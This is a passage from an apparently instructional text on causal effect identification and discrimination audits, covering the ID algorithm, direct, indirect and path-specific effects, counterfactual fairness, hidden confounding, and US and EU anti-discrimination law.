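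For the exact definition, we need some terms, which Väänänen, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What Should We Measure Next?*, set out clearly. A forest is a graph in which every variable has at most one child. A C-forest is a forest whose variables form a single c-component. Its root set R consists of the variables without children. A hedge for P(y | do(x)) is a pair of C-forests, F and F′, both made of variables and edges from G, such that

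- F and F′ have the same root set R,
- F′ is a smaller part of F,
- F contains at least one variable in X, and F′ contains none, and
- every variable in R is an ancestor of Y in the graph without the arrows into X.

In the example with the extra arrow, F contains all five variables with the arrows A → Y₁ and C₁ → C₂ → Y₂, and F′ is F without A. The root set is {Y₁, Y₂}. We have to omit the arrow C₁ → A because C₁ would otherwise have two children. As Väänänen and colleagues note, this is why the pair of graphs that ID returns is not itself a hedge, though removing arrows from it can produce one. The pair also shows the auditor which hidden causes prevent identification, which helps in deciding what to measure next.

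The bow graph is the smallest hedge. F consists of A and Y with both their edges, F′ is Y alone, and Y is the root. No hedge can be smaller, because F must contain an intervened variable and F′ at least one other variable. Two variables need a bidirected edge to form a c-component, and A needs an arrow into Y because it cannot be a root, so any two-variable hedge is a bow.

A corollary in Shpitser and Pearl's 2006 paper wrongly implied that an effect is identifiable only if there is no hedge for any subset of the interventions and outcomes. *When does the ID algorithm fail?* (Shpitser, 2023) gives a counterexample. We can illustrate it with the firm that chooses its agency according to the advertised pay, if we add an arrow from the agency to the decision. The effect of sex alone is then not identifiable, because pay, sex and the decision form a hedge. But an auditor can still use the formula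 from the original example to find what the hiring rate would be if every vacancy went through one particular agency and all applicants were women, although the result now depends on the agency. Intervening on more variables can therefore make an effect identifiable. The correct criterion concerns only hedges for the full set of interventions and outcomes, and the mistake does not affect the algorithm.

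### Why a failure is final

ID is complete, meaning it fails only if the effect is not identifiable. The proof has two steps. The first shows that a failure at line 5 always yields a hedge for the original question. By that point, lines 2 and 3 have ensured that every remaining variable influences the outcomes, so we can delete arrows until each variable has at most one child.

The other step is to build two models from the hedge, as we did for the two firms. Every hidden common cause is a fair coin, and in the first model each variable in F is the ⊕ of its parents, including the coins. Each coin enters two variables, and each variable passes its value along a single route to a root. Each coin therefore counts twice among the roots and cancels out, so the number of roots equal to 1 is always even. In the second model, the variables in F′ do not depend on anything outside F′, and the number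 of roots equal to 1 is still even. The two models produce the same records.

Intervening on a variable in F cuts it off from the coins that feed it. In the first model, some coins then count only once, so the number of roots equal to 1 is odd half the time. In the second model, that number is always even. If the outcomes are not the roots, we let the variables in between pass this difference on to the outcomes. For the bow graph, this method gives the earlier models, in which Y is either A ⊕ U or always 0.

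Every line of ID uses only ordinary probability and the do-calculus, so the do-calculus is complete for this problem too. Huang and Valtorta independently proved that Identify is complete. They also extended the result to graphs where a hidden variable can have its own causes and any number of effects.

Huang and Valtorta also use the fact that adding an edge never makes an unidentifiable effect identifiable. An auditor who is unsure about an edge should therefore include it. If ID still returns a formula, that formula is correct whether or not the edge belongs in the graph. If ID fails, no other method can recover the effect from the same records and graph without a further assumption.

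Whether the do-calculus is complete depends on what data the auditor has. Kivva and colleagues give the first formal definition of this completeness and confirm it for the standard problem, in which one file contains all the recorded variables. But they also construct a case with three separate tables, each covering only two of four variables. The tables determine the joint distribution of two variables that never appear in the same table, yet no sequence of do-calculus rules and ordinary probability steps derives it. An auditor who can only obtain separate extracts from a firm's records therefore cannot conclude that a quantity is unidentifiable just because the do-calculus fails to derive it.

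### Running the algorithm

Shpitser describes a modern version of ID that shows why the search is fast. It removes variables one at a time by "fixing" them, which means deleting the edges into them and dividing the distribution by the matching conditional probability. We can fix a variable if none of its descendants is connected to it by a path of bidirected edges. Fixing only deletes edges, so fixing one variable never prevents us from fixing another later. The algorithm therefore never has to go back and try a different order, and its running time grows only as a low power of the number of variables.

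Tikka and Karvanen's R package, causaleffect, takes a graph and a causal query and either returns a formula for the effect or reports that it failed to find one. When they published it, they knew of no other R package with a complete algorithm. They also describe DAGitty, a free program that finds sets of variables to adjust for. DAGitty does not have a complete criterion, so if it finds no such set, the effect may still be identifiable by another method.

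The package can also handle questions about a subgroup, such as what the hiring rate among applicants with a certificate would be if all applicants were women. This rate is P(y | do(a), z), where z means having a certificate. Shpitser and Pearl extended ID to such questions in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012), and the extended algorithm is also complete. It first uses rule 2 of the do-calculus to turn as many conditions as possible into interventions. It then runs ID on the outcome and the remaining conditions together, and divides the result by its sum over the outcome's values.

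### Positivity

The definition of identifiability assumes that every combination of recorded values occurs, but an ID formula can often be used even when some combinations never occur. The formula in the worked example only requires each agency to supply both men and women, so it still works if the large agency never handles senior posts.

Some condition of this kind is necessary. In *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (2024), Chen and Darwiche prove that if A is an ancestor of Y, identifying the effect of A on Y requires assuming that every value of A occurs. According to *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (2022), Shpitser and Pearl's condition is that every value of the intervened variables occurs with every combination of values of their recorded parents.

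This condition can be too weak. In the nursery example, sex has no recorded parents, so the condition only requires that both men and women apply. But the front-door formula also uses the hiring rate for men with childcare certificates, which the file would not contain if no male applicant had one. Checking every combination that the final formula conditions on is safer.

Positivity also matters for proofs that an effect is not identifiable. *On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects* (2023) notes that derivations often cancel a probability from both sides of an equation, which is valid only if that probability is not zero. Some later papers extended ID to auditors who also have experimental data, but their attempted completeness proofs used pairs of models in which some combinations of values never occur. Such a pair does not show that the effect is unidentifiable when every combination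 occurs.

### Knowledge that the graph leaves out

When ID fails, knowledge beyond the graph and the records can still make the effect identifiable. Suppose an unrecorded agency influences both the applicant's sex and the decision, so ID fails. The auditor then learns that the firm uses exactly one agency in each region, and the records include the region. Chen and Darwiche show that in a graph of this form, adjusting for the region identifies the effect, provided that the region has no other connection with sex or the decision. The auditor does not need to know which agency serves which region, only that the region determines the agency. If a region had two agencies, the adjustment would leave some confounding.

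Assumptions about the size of effects can also help identify them. Suppose a firm advertises on two websites, and the choice of site affects the decision only through the applicants' sex. Hidden common causes still connect sex and the decision, but not the site and the decision. Wu and Robeva use a graph like this as an example of an effect that is not identifiable. Now suppose men make up 40% of applicants on one site and 60% on the other, and the hiring rates are 50% and 48% respectively. If being a man changes every applicant's chance of a job by the same amount, that amount must be −2/20, or −10 percentage points. The figure depends on assuming a constant effect, which is hard to defend if some managers prefer women and others do not.

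ID decides whether an effect is identifiable for every possible distribution of the records. When an effect is not, the particular distribution in the file occasionally still determines it. Chen and Darwiche (2024), in *Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects*, give a graph where this happens for certain distributions. They also prove that it never happens with the bow graph as long as every combination of values occurs.

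### When nobody knows the graph

Wu and Robeva note that complete algorithms need a fully specified graph, which is rarely available. One alternative is to infer what we can about the graph from the independences in the records. The result is a partial ancestral graph, which represents all the causal graphs that imply the same independences. Running ID on each of these graphs is usually impractical, because their number can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

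Chen and Mooij (2026), in *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias*, developed an algorithm that works directly on the partial ancestral graph. It returns a formula only if that formula is correct for every graph in the class, and it fails if the effect is unidentifiable in any of them. For example, if every two of sex, certificates and decisions are associated, even among applicants with the same value of the third, the records contain no independences to learn from. The class then includes graphs with a bow, so the algorithm fails. An auditor who knows how the firm works can usually rule out many of these graphs.

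### Records of selected people

So far we have assumed that the file describes everyone the question is about. Often it covers only people who passed an earlier stage, such as applicants whom an agency put forward. This is selection bias, and it can distort the estimated effect even without hidden common causes. Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification*, distinguish the average effect in the whole population from the average effect among those selected.

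Suppose half of an agency's applicants are skilled, and it puts forward 80% of the skilled ones and 20% of the others, regardless of sex. The firm is 10 percentage points less likely to hire a skilled man than a skilled woman, and treats unskilled men and women alike. Skilled people make up 80% of the firm's file, so the average effect of being a man in the file is −8 points. Among all the agency's applicants, it is −5 points. The auditor can compute the −5 only with outside information about what share of the agency's applicants are skilled, or with further assumptions.

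Qiu and colleagues prove that such assumptions are sufficient exactly when any two populations that satisfy them but have different average effects also produce different records after selection. This holds, for example, if the file omits everyone in some category and the logarithms of the relevant probability densities are polynomials. The auditor can then extend the curves from the people in the file to those who are missing. But the answer for the missing people comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curves, and the auditor cannot use the file to check whether that shape is right for them. The result also assumes no hidden confounding, which is often the main worry in an audit.

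Chen and Mooij allow hidden common causes, but their results concern the people who are selected. *Causal Effect Identification in a Sub-Population with Latent Variables* (2024) also concerns the selected people, and it assumes that the graph is known. If the attribute itself affects selection, these results need careful reading, because Chen and Mooij define the effect for the people who would be selected under the intervention. If the police arrest Black people for minor offences but white people only for serious ones, the people they would arrest if everyone were white are not the same group as the people in the file. For an audit of prosecutors' decisions, the effect of perceived race among the people actually arrested is probably more useful.

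## The quantities a discrimination audit estimates

An auditor can use the ID algorithm to check whether the records determine a quantity, but has to choose the quantity first. Makhlouf and colleagues compare nineteen causal definitions of fairness, many of which build on the few quantities in the table below. As before, a1 stands for a man, a0 for a woman, y for being hired and Y(a1) for the decision an applicant would receive as a man. M(a0) stands for the qualifications the same applicant would have as a woman. Y(a1, M(a0)) is the decision the applicant would receive if the firm treated him or her as a man but his or her qualifications were M(a0).

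| Quantity | Definition | Question | Identifiable in a Markovian model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | P(y \| a1) − P(y \| a0) | How far apart are men's and women's hiring rates? | Yes, by counting |
| Total effect | P(y \| do(a1)) − P(y \| do(a0)) | How would the rate differ if all applicants were men rather than women? | Yes |
| Effect on the treated | P(Y(a1) = 1 \| a) − P(Y(a0) = 1 \| a) | What is the total effect among applicants who actually have A = a? | Yes |
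| Controlled direct effect | P(y \| do(a1), do(m)) − P(y \| do(a0), do(m)) | How would it differ if everyone also had the same qualifications m? | Yes |
| Natural direct effect | P(Y(a1, M(a0)) = 1) − P(Y(a0) = 1) | What if the firm treated everyone as men, but qualifications stayed as they would be for women? | Yes, if M includes every mediator |
| Natural indirect effect | P(Y(a0, M(a1)) = 1) − P(Y(a0) = 1) | What if the firm treated everyone as women, but qualifications became those they would have as men? | Yes, if M includes every mediator |
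| Path-specific effect | As above, with a separate value of A for each path | How much of the effect runs along certain paths only? | Only without a recanting witness |
| Counterfactual fairness | P(Y(a1) = 1 \| a, m, c) = P(Y(a0) = 1 \| a, m, c) | Would people with this exact record have fared the same as members of the other sex? | No, if there are mediators |

### The same effect for different people

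The total effect is an average over everyone in the file. The effect on the treated, a name from medical research, covers only the people who actually have one value of A. To compute it, we adjust for the common causes as before, but weight them by their shares in that group:

Σ_c [P(y | a1, c) − P(y | a0, c)] P(c | a).

In the teacher example, this makes a large difference. The actual dismissal rate was 5.8% both for teachers with low-scoring classes and for teachers with high-scoring classes. Teachers with low-scoring classes mostly work in poor neighbourhoods, and if they had had high-scoring classes, their dismissal rate would have been 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 6.75% = 2.95%. Teachers with high-scoring classes mostly work in rich neighbourhoods, and if they had had low-scoring classes, their rate would have been 20.2%. So a low-scoring class added 2.85 percentage points to the risk of the teachers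 who had one, and would have added 14.4 points for the others. The total effect of 8.6 points is the average of the two. If the teachers with low-scoring classes sued for compensation, the relevant figure would be 2.85 points.

When A has two values, anyone who knows the interventional rates can calculate the effect on the treated by subtraction. If every teacher had a low-scoring class, 13% would lose their jobs. Half did have such a class, and 5.8% of that half lost their jobs, so the rate for the other half, if they had also had a low-scoring class, must be 2 × 13% − 5.8% = 20.2%.

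### Direct and indirect effects

A controlled direct effect fixes the mediators at chosen values, so there is one for every value of M. It has no indirect counterpart. As Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, point out, it is unclear at what values we should hold the other variables to isolate an indirect effect. Natural effects avoid this difficulty by giving each applicant the mediator values that he or she would have had as a man or as a woman. With common causes C on file, the formulas are:

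- natural direct effect = Σ [P(y | a1, m, c) − P(y | a0, m, c)] P(m | a0, c) P(c)
- natural indirect effect = Σ P(y | a0, m, c) [P(m | a1, c) − P(m | a0, c)] P(c)

with sums over m and c. Both formulas assume that, among people with the same C, the decision an applicant would get as a man with qualifications m is independent of the qualifications the applicant would have as a woman. In a Markovian model this holds, because qualifications and decisions have separate background factors, but no experiment can check it.

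In the Berkeley model of Plečko and Bareinboim, the admission rate for both sexes is 80% in science and 10% in arts. The overall admission rate is 14 points higher for men because 70% of men and 50% of women choose science. For the natural direct effect, we combine men's admission rates in each department with women's choices of department, which gives 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%. This is the rate women already have, so the direct effect is zero. For the natural indirect effect, we combine women's admission rates with men's choices, which gives 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 10% = 59%. This is 14 points above women's actual rate, so the whole gap is indirect. In a rival model with the same gap, where only sex matters for admission, the same calculations give a direct effect of 14 points and an indirect effect of zero. The auditor can tell the two models apart by comparing men's and women's admission rates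 within departments.

Direct and indirect effects do not always add up to the total effect. Suppose the university admitted 80% of the men who applied for science and 10% of all other applicants. Women's admission rate would be 10% and men's 59%, so the total effect would be 49 points. The natural direct effect is 45% − 10% = 35 points. The natural indirect effect is zero, because women have the same chance in every department, so choosing as men do would not change their rate. The remaining 14 points arise because men choose science more often than women do and the science department favours men. The total effect always equals the natural direct effect minus the indirect effect measured in the opposite direction, starting from men. If men chose departments as women do, their rate would change by 45% − 59% = −14 points, and 35 − (−14) = 49. Reporting only the zero would suggest that department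 choice plays no part in the gap, so it is better for an auditor to report the indirect effect in both directions.

### The Standard Fairness Model

A personnel file may have dozens of columns, and drawing every causal arrow between them is hard. Plečko and Bareinboim offer a template, the Standard Fairness Model, that only requires the auditor to sort the columns into four groups: the attribute A, the common causes C (which A does not influence), the mediators M, and the decision Y. Arrows lead from A to M and Y, from C to M and Y, and from M to Y. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the arrows within C and within M do not affect the total, direct and indirect effects, whether for everyone, for one sex, or for people with the same C.

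The template also contains a bidirected edge between A and C, so it is not strictly Markovian. This edge allows for associations whose origin nobody recorded. For example, China's one-child policy applied mainly in cities and shifted the sex ratio there towards men, so place of residence can be associated with sex although neither causes the other. Adjusting for C blocks every back-door path through the edge, so the edge does not cause confounding after this adjustment. The template allows no other hidden common causes between the groups, an assumption that records of past decisions often violate.

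Under this model, the total variation splits into three parts:

total variation = natural direct effect − reversed natural indirect effect + spurious part.

The spurious part compares what we observe with what we would see under intervention:

[P(y | a1) − P(y | do(a1))] − [P(y | a0) − P(y | do(a0))].

The spurious part measures the association that comes from C. In the Berkeley model it is zero. In the teacher example, the total effect of a low-scoring class is 8.6 points and the spurious part is −8.6 points, so they cancel and the observed rates are equal. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) divides the spurious part among the individual common causes.

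Splitting the gap is useful because each part can be non-zero only if the corresponding route exists. A gap in hiring rates may come from any route, but a non-zero natural direct effect implies an arrow from A to Y. That arrow can also exist when the natural direct effect is zero. Plečko and Bareinboim give the example of a start-up that is 20 points more likely to hire a young man than a young woman, and 20 points more likely to hire an older woman than an older man. Half the applicants are young, so the natural direct effect is zero, although the firm considers sex in every decision. Among female applicants, who are younger on average, the direct effect of being a man is between 3 and 4 points. Within each age group it is 20 points, in opposite directions. Auditors should therefore compute direct effects separately for different values of C whenever they have enough records.

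### How the assumed graph decides the answer: the Adult income data

The way an auditor sorts columns into groups can determine the audit's conclusion. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that takes a dataset sorted this way, computes the effects and has a language model write a report about them. The paper applies the program to the Adult data, US census records that researchers often use to test fairness methods. The outcome was whether a person earned $50,000 a year or less.

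In one analysis, education was the common cause and weekly working hours were the mediator. Women were about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income, and the direct effect of sex was about 16 points. In another analysis, the common causes were native country and "relationship" (a person's position in the household), and the mediators were hours and occupation. The total effect of sex was only 0.5 points. The program attributed 97% of the gap to the common causes, almost all of it to relationship, and Berarducci and colleagues concluded that there was no substantial discrimination.

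The paper's conclusion depends on assuming that sex does not influence the relationship column. But in the Adult data this column distinguishes husbands from wives, so sex helps determine its value. If we treated it as a mediator instead, native country would be the only common cause left. Since native country contributes almost nothing to the spurious part, nearly all of the 17-point gap would probably then count as an effect of sex. The paper does treat relationship as a mediator when it analyses race. The other analysis has a similar weakness, because sex may well influence how much education people get.

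Adjusting for relationship also comes close to violating positivity, because hardly any wives are men. The program still returns a number, since it adds imaginary records to every combination of values before computing the rates. The observed gap does not depend on any graph, so these added records may also explain why it fell from 19 to 17 points between the two analyses. A language model given only the computed effects cannot detect any of this, so somebody who knows what the columns mean has to check the grouping before the program runs.

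### Path-specific effects and the recanting witness

Sometimes an auditor wants to divide the indirect effect further. Suppose women take career breaks more often than men, and breaks make skills go out of date. A firm may reasonably reject applicants with outdated skills, but perhaps it should not penalise the break itself. The graph is A → M₁ → M₂ → Y with an arrow M₁ → Y, where M₁ is a career break and M₂ is outdated skills. The auditor wants the effect of sex along the path A → M₁ → M₂ → Y, excluding the effect along A → M₁ → Y.

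To compute it, we would need the women's hiring rate if they had the skills they would have as men, while the firm still saw the breaks they took as women. Each woman's M₁ would then need to have its value for a man when it influences skills and its value for a woman when it influences the firm. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a *recanting witness*, after a witness who changes their story. A variable R is a recanting witness if A influences R along a selected path, one path from R to Y is selected, and another is not.

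They prove that the effect is then not identifiable, even from the results of every possible experiment. Their example uses two models, which we can adapt to the firm. In both, the applicants fall into three equal groups:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, as a woman | No break | Break | Break |
| Model 1, as a man | Break | No break | No break |
| Model 2, as a woman | Break | Break | No break |
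| Model 2, as a man | Break | No break | No break |

In both models, two thirds of women and one third of men take a break. Everyone who takes a break has outdated skills, and nobody else does. The firm hires half of the applicants who have neither a break nor outdated skills, and none of the others. It therefore hires one sixth of the women and one third of the men in both models.

Now suppose each woman had the skills she would have as a man. In model 1, everyone takes a break either as a woman or as a man, so every woman would have either a break or outdated skills, and the firm would hire none of them. In model 2, the women in group 3 would have neither, and the firm would hire half of them, which is one sixth of all women. The change in skills would therefore reduce the number of women hired to zero in model 1 but leave it the same in model 2, even though neither model has hidden common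 causes and both would give the same results in any experiment.

*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that in Markovian models, the absence of a recanting witness is also sufficient for identifiability. The natural effects in the table meet this condition because they assign values of A only to the arrows that leave A. If the auditor treats breaks and skills as one group of mediators, their joint indirect effect is identifiable. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) considers a graph in which A also influences M₂ and Y directly. In that graph, the effects along A → Y and A → M₂ → Y are still identifiable, and only the separate effects along the two paths through M₁ are not.

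Further assumptions can restore identifiability. In a linear model, the effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows, so it does not matter which women would also have taken a break as men. Another option is to assume that anyone who would take a break as a man would also take one as a woman, which rules out model 1 and fixes the size of each group. An auditor can also ask whether the firm penalises breaks, a question that involves no recanting witness. If some applicants with breaks have kept their skills current, the auditor can answer it by comparing them with equally skilled applicants without breaks.

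### Counterfactual fairness

In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) call a decision fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Their formula conditions on a person's record, including the mediators. Plečko and Bareinboim note that the original wording could refer either to each individual or to an average over people with the same record. They prove that neither version is identifiable from the records and the graph in a Markovian model with at least one mediator.

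We can see why in the Berkeley model. Women choose science if ε₂, their inclination, is below 0.5, and men if it is below 0.7. Consider an alternative model in which men choose science if ε₂ is above 0.3. Again 70% of men choose science, and nothing else changes, so the records, the graph and the independence of the background factors are all the same. But the two models differ about what individual women would have done as men:

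| | Women who chose science | Women who chose arts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual admission rate | 80% | 10% |
| Rate as men, original model | 80% | 38% |
| Rate as men, alternative model | 38% | 80% |

In the original model, all the women who chose science would still have chosen it as men, and 40% of those who chose arts would have switched to science. In the alternative model, 60% of the women who chose science would have chosen arts as men, and all the women who chose arts would have chosen science. In both models, being men would have raised the women's admission rate by 14 percentage points on average. But for the women who chose science, the effect is zero in the original model and −42 percentage points in the alternative.

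The records show how often men and women choose each department, but not what a particular woman would have chosen as a man. We need to know this once we condition on her own choice. It would be enough to assume that no woman who chose science would have chosen arts as a man, but the auditor would have to defend that assumption.

Counterfactual fairness is easier to achieve in a new system than to test in an old one. According to *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), a predictor is counterfactually fair if A does not cause any of its inputs. Kusner and colleagues applied the idea to predicting law students' grades from their earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Race and sex may affect both inputs. One version of their predictor, described in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024), therefore estimates each student's expected scores and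 uses only the difference between the actual and expected scores. This method assumes the missing correspondence, so that a woman who scored five points above the average for women would have scored five points above the average for men had she been a man.

A decision process can also satisfy counterfactual fairness and still discriminate. In another example from Plečko and Bareinboim, women perform better than men in their jobs, and an executive pays men more than women for the same performance. The two differences cancel exactly, so each woman earns what she would have earned as a man. The natural direct effect would reveal the executive's bias.

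### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disadvantages a group and that the employer cannot justify as necessary for the job. Plečko and Bareinboim associate disparate treatment with the direct effect, and disparate impact with the indirect effect and the spurious part, excluding anything that runs through variables that count as a business necessity. At Berkeley, the direct effect is zero, so there is no disparate treatment. Whether the 14 points are a disparate impact depends on whether the university may let each department set its own admission rate.

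This is a useful first approximation, but it fails in several cases. An effect is direct only relative to the mediators recorded in the data. If a firm scores interviews but leaves the scores out of the data, any effect of sex through those scores will look direct, even if the scoring was fair. The law also sometimes treats a mediator as if it were the attribute itself. Pregnancy is a mediator between sex and hiring in a causal graph, but the US Pregnancy Discrimination Act of 1978 defines discrimination because of pregnancy as sex discrimination, and the European Court of Justice ruled in *Dekker* (1990) that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct discrimination.

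Disparate impact also concerns a different cause, the firm's policy. The US Supreme Court held in 2015, in a housing case, that a statistical disparity is not enough unless the plaintiff can point to a policy that causes it. A court therefore needs to know how the gap would change if the firm changed its policy, whereas the quantities in the table show how decisions would change if people's sex changed. A lender that rejects applicants from certain postcodes may cause a large racial gap even if race has no effect on where people live and the total effect of race on the lender's decisions is zero.

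In employment, both doctrines come from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. For disparate treatment, the Supreme Court described a counterfactual test in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which involves changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. Congress wrote disparate impact into the act in 1991. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII themselves, because an executive order cannot repeal a statute, but they can expect little help from the federal government.

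EU law makes a similar distinction. Under the directives on race (2000) and on sex in employment (2006), direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation. The words "would be" allow a comparison with a hypothetical person. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. If a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. An auditor's evidence can therefore matter in court even if it does not identify an effect.

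The EU's 2023 directive on pay transparency, which member states had to adopt into national law by June 2026, uses observed pay gaps. An employer that has to report its pay gap must review its pay structure with workers' representatives if average pay for men and women in the same category of work differs by at least 5% and the employer can neither justify the difference nor promptly correct it. Because this gap is measured within categories of work, it resembles a direct effect and would miss discrimination in who gets the better-paid work.

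### Can sex or race be a cause?

Every quantity in the table except total variation requires us to imagine a person with a different sex or race. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Paul Holland (1986) argued that such attributes cannot be causes in the sense that matters for experiments. He summarized this as "no causation without manipulation", a slogan he credited jointly to himself and Donald Rubin. We can ask what difference coaching made to a student because the same student could have gone without it, but nobody can expose the same student to being a man and to being a woman.

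Plečko and Bareinboim accept that nobody intends to set anyone's sex or race, but reply that once we have a structural causal model, the effect has a precise meaning and we can use it to separate causal from spurious routes. This answers the complaint that the quantity is undefined, but leaves open whether a model in which sex has its own equation, separate from everything else, describes anything real.

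Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2020) deny that it does, in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* Drawing an arrow from sex to department choice assumes that sex exists by itself, that it causes certain choices, and that we could change this link without changing what sex is. They argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in a particular society. If the association of science with men is part of what sex is at Berkeley, then holding everything else fixed when we ask how the university would treat a woman leaves out some of what made her treatment discrimination. They object to modularity, the assumption behind the truncated factorisation.

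Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, raise a related problem for counterfactual fairness. To apply it, we must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to ours. "Had she been a man" might mean a man from birth, with a different upbringing and perhaps a different career, or it might mean the same application with a man's name on it. The graph does not determine which reading the auditor should use, and the two can give different answers.

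One response, proposed in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, is to keep a person's race as it is and look for different starting conditions that could have led to a different outcome. This avoids the objection, but it no longer shows whether race made a difference to the decision, and a claim of disparate treatment usually alleges that it did.

Another response is to replace the attribute with something that people can change. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory of direct and indirect effects that keeps Holland's slogan and makes claims about mediation testable in future experiments. The earlier example of applicants who remove signs of race from their CVs follows this approach. In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2022), the philosopher Naftali Weinberger points out that many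 discrimination experiments already work this way, because they change a signal of race rather than race itself.

### Perceived sex as the cause

James Greiner and Donald Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose studying the attribute as the decision-maker perceives it. The intervention then happens at a particular moment, such as when a manager first reads the name on an application. We can imagine changing the name, and experimenters do so. The proposal makes the question much more specific, but it does not satisfy every critic, since a name may also suggest class, age or religion, and it is not obvious which of these associations belong to race or sex.

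The choice of cause also changes which variables the auditor must adjust for. Let S be an applicant's actual sex and A the sex that the manager perceives. The graph contains S → A → Y and S → M → Y, where M is the applicant's qualifications and Y is the outcome. If the cause is S, then M is a mediator, and adjusting for it removes part of the total effect. If the cause is A, then M is a confounder that the auditor has to adjust for, because it precedes the manager's perception and lies on the back-door path A ← S → M → Y.

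Adjusting for department in the Berkeley model hid the 14-point total effect of sex, but it correctly shows that perceived sex has no effect. In the nursery example, suppose again that managers prefer women and nothing is confounded:

| | Total effect of actual sex | Effect of perceived sex |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust for department or certificate? | No | Yes |
| Berkeley, effect of being a man | +14 points | 0 |
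| Nurseries, effect of being a man | −36 points | −20 points |

At the nurseries, the remaining 16 points arise because men are less likely to have a certificate. Someone who holds a nursery responsible only for its managers' decisions will prefer the figure of −20, while someone who also holds it responsible for the effects of requiring a certificate will want to know about the other 16.

Perceived sex is easier to imagine changing than actual sex, but its effect is usually harder to recover from records. Suppose women on average write better cover letters, managers read the letters, and the file omits them. Omitting the letters doesn't bias an estimate of the effect of actual sex, because they are a mediator of that effect. But they act as a hidden common cause when the auditor estimates the effect of perceived sex, because actual sex influences both what the manager perceives and the quality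 of the letter. A and Y therefore form a bow. The auditor cannot remove this link by adjusting for actual sex, because managers almost always perceive it correctly, so the file contains too few exceptions.

The effect of perceived sex also depends on when the perception happens. Suppose a firm gives its best training to young men and later promotes the best-trained employees, regardless of sex. If we measure the effect of perception at the promotion decision, training is a confounder, and we find no effect after adjusting for it. If we measure the effect of perception from the employees' first day, training is a mediator, and the whole difference in promotions that it produces counts as an effect of perceived sex.

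## Hidden common causes in records of past decisions

If there are no hidden common causes, most of the measures an auditor might want are identifiable. But employers, lenders and police forces keep records for their own purposes, and those records often omit a factor that influenced the decision. The variables this factor affects determine which measures the auditor can no longer identify.

### Where a hidden cause can sit

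Take the usual graph, in which the attribute A affects the decision Y both directly and through a mediator M. A single hidden cause can connect any two of the three variables:

| Hidden cause of | Possible example | No longer identifiable | Still identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and Y | Parents' wealth, which is linked with race and which a lender knows about | Total and direct effects | Indirect effect within each group |
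| A and M | Childhood neighbourhood, which is linked with race and affects exam results | Total and indirect effects | Direct effect at given exam results |
| M and Y | An interviewer's impression, which affects both the score on file and the decision | Direct and indirect effects | Total effect |

A hidden cause of both A and Y forms a bow. If a lender knows which applicants have wealthy parents but the file doesn't record it, the racial gap among applicants with the same credit score combines the effects of race and parents' wealth. As in the nursery example, the auditor can still compute the part of the effect that passes through the mediator, as long as parents' wealth doesn't influence credit scores.

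When race (A) and exam results (M) share a hidden cause, such as neighbourhood, the auditor cannot tell how much of the racial gap in results is an effect of race, and so cannot estimate the indirect or total effect. But an employer who sees only applicants' race and results does not respond to the neighbourhood itself, so comparing applicants of different races with the same results still measures direct discrimination.

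In practice, one factor often connects all three variables. Family background, for example, is linked with race, affects exam results, and may help an applicant through contacts or manners. When this happens, none of the effects in the table is identifiable. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, point out that in the United States and many other Western countries, a child's race is correlated at birth with the family's education, social position and neighbourhood. Adding the parents' race to the graph does not solve the problem, because it was correlated with the same things a generation earlier.

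Sex shares far fewer plausible causes with a decision, since a family's wealth or address has almost no influence on whether a child is a girl or a boy. The recruitment agencies in the earlier examples are linked with sex through selection, because an agency changes which men and women the firm sees but doesn't change anyone's sex. In an audit for sex discrimination, the problem therefore usually comes from a hidden common cause of M and Y, or from how people came to be in the file.

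### A hidden cause of the mediator and the decision

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a university, and half of each group live in the state. Let A be 1 for a man, U be 1 for someone who lives in the state, M be 1 for someone who applies to science rather than arts, and Y be 1 for someone the university admits. The probabilities are:

- P(M = 1) = 0.1 + 0.4A + 0.4U
- P(Y = 1) = 0.2 + 0.6U

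The university admits 80% of residents and 20% of everyone else, whatever their sex or department. The file does not include residence.

| | Applicants | Share living in the state | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, science | 300 | 83.3% | 70% |
| Men, science | 700 | 64.3% | 58.6% |
| Women, arts | 700 | 35.7% | 41.4% |
| Men, arts | 300 | 16.7% | 30% |

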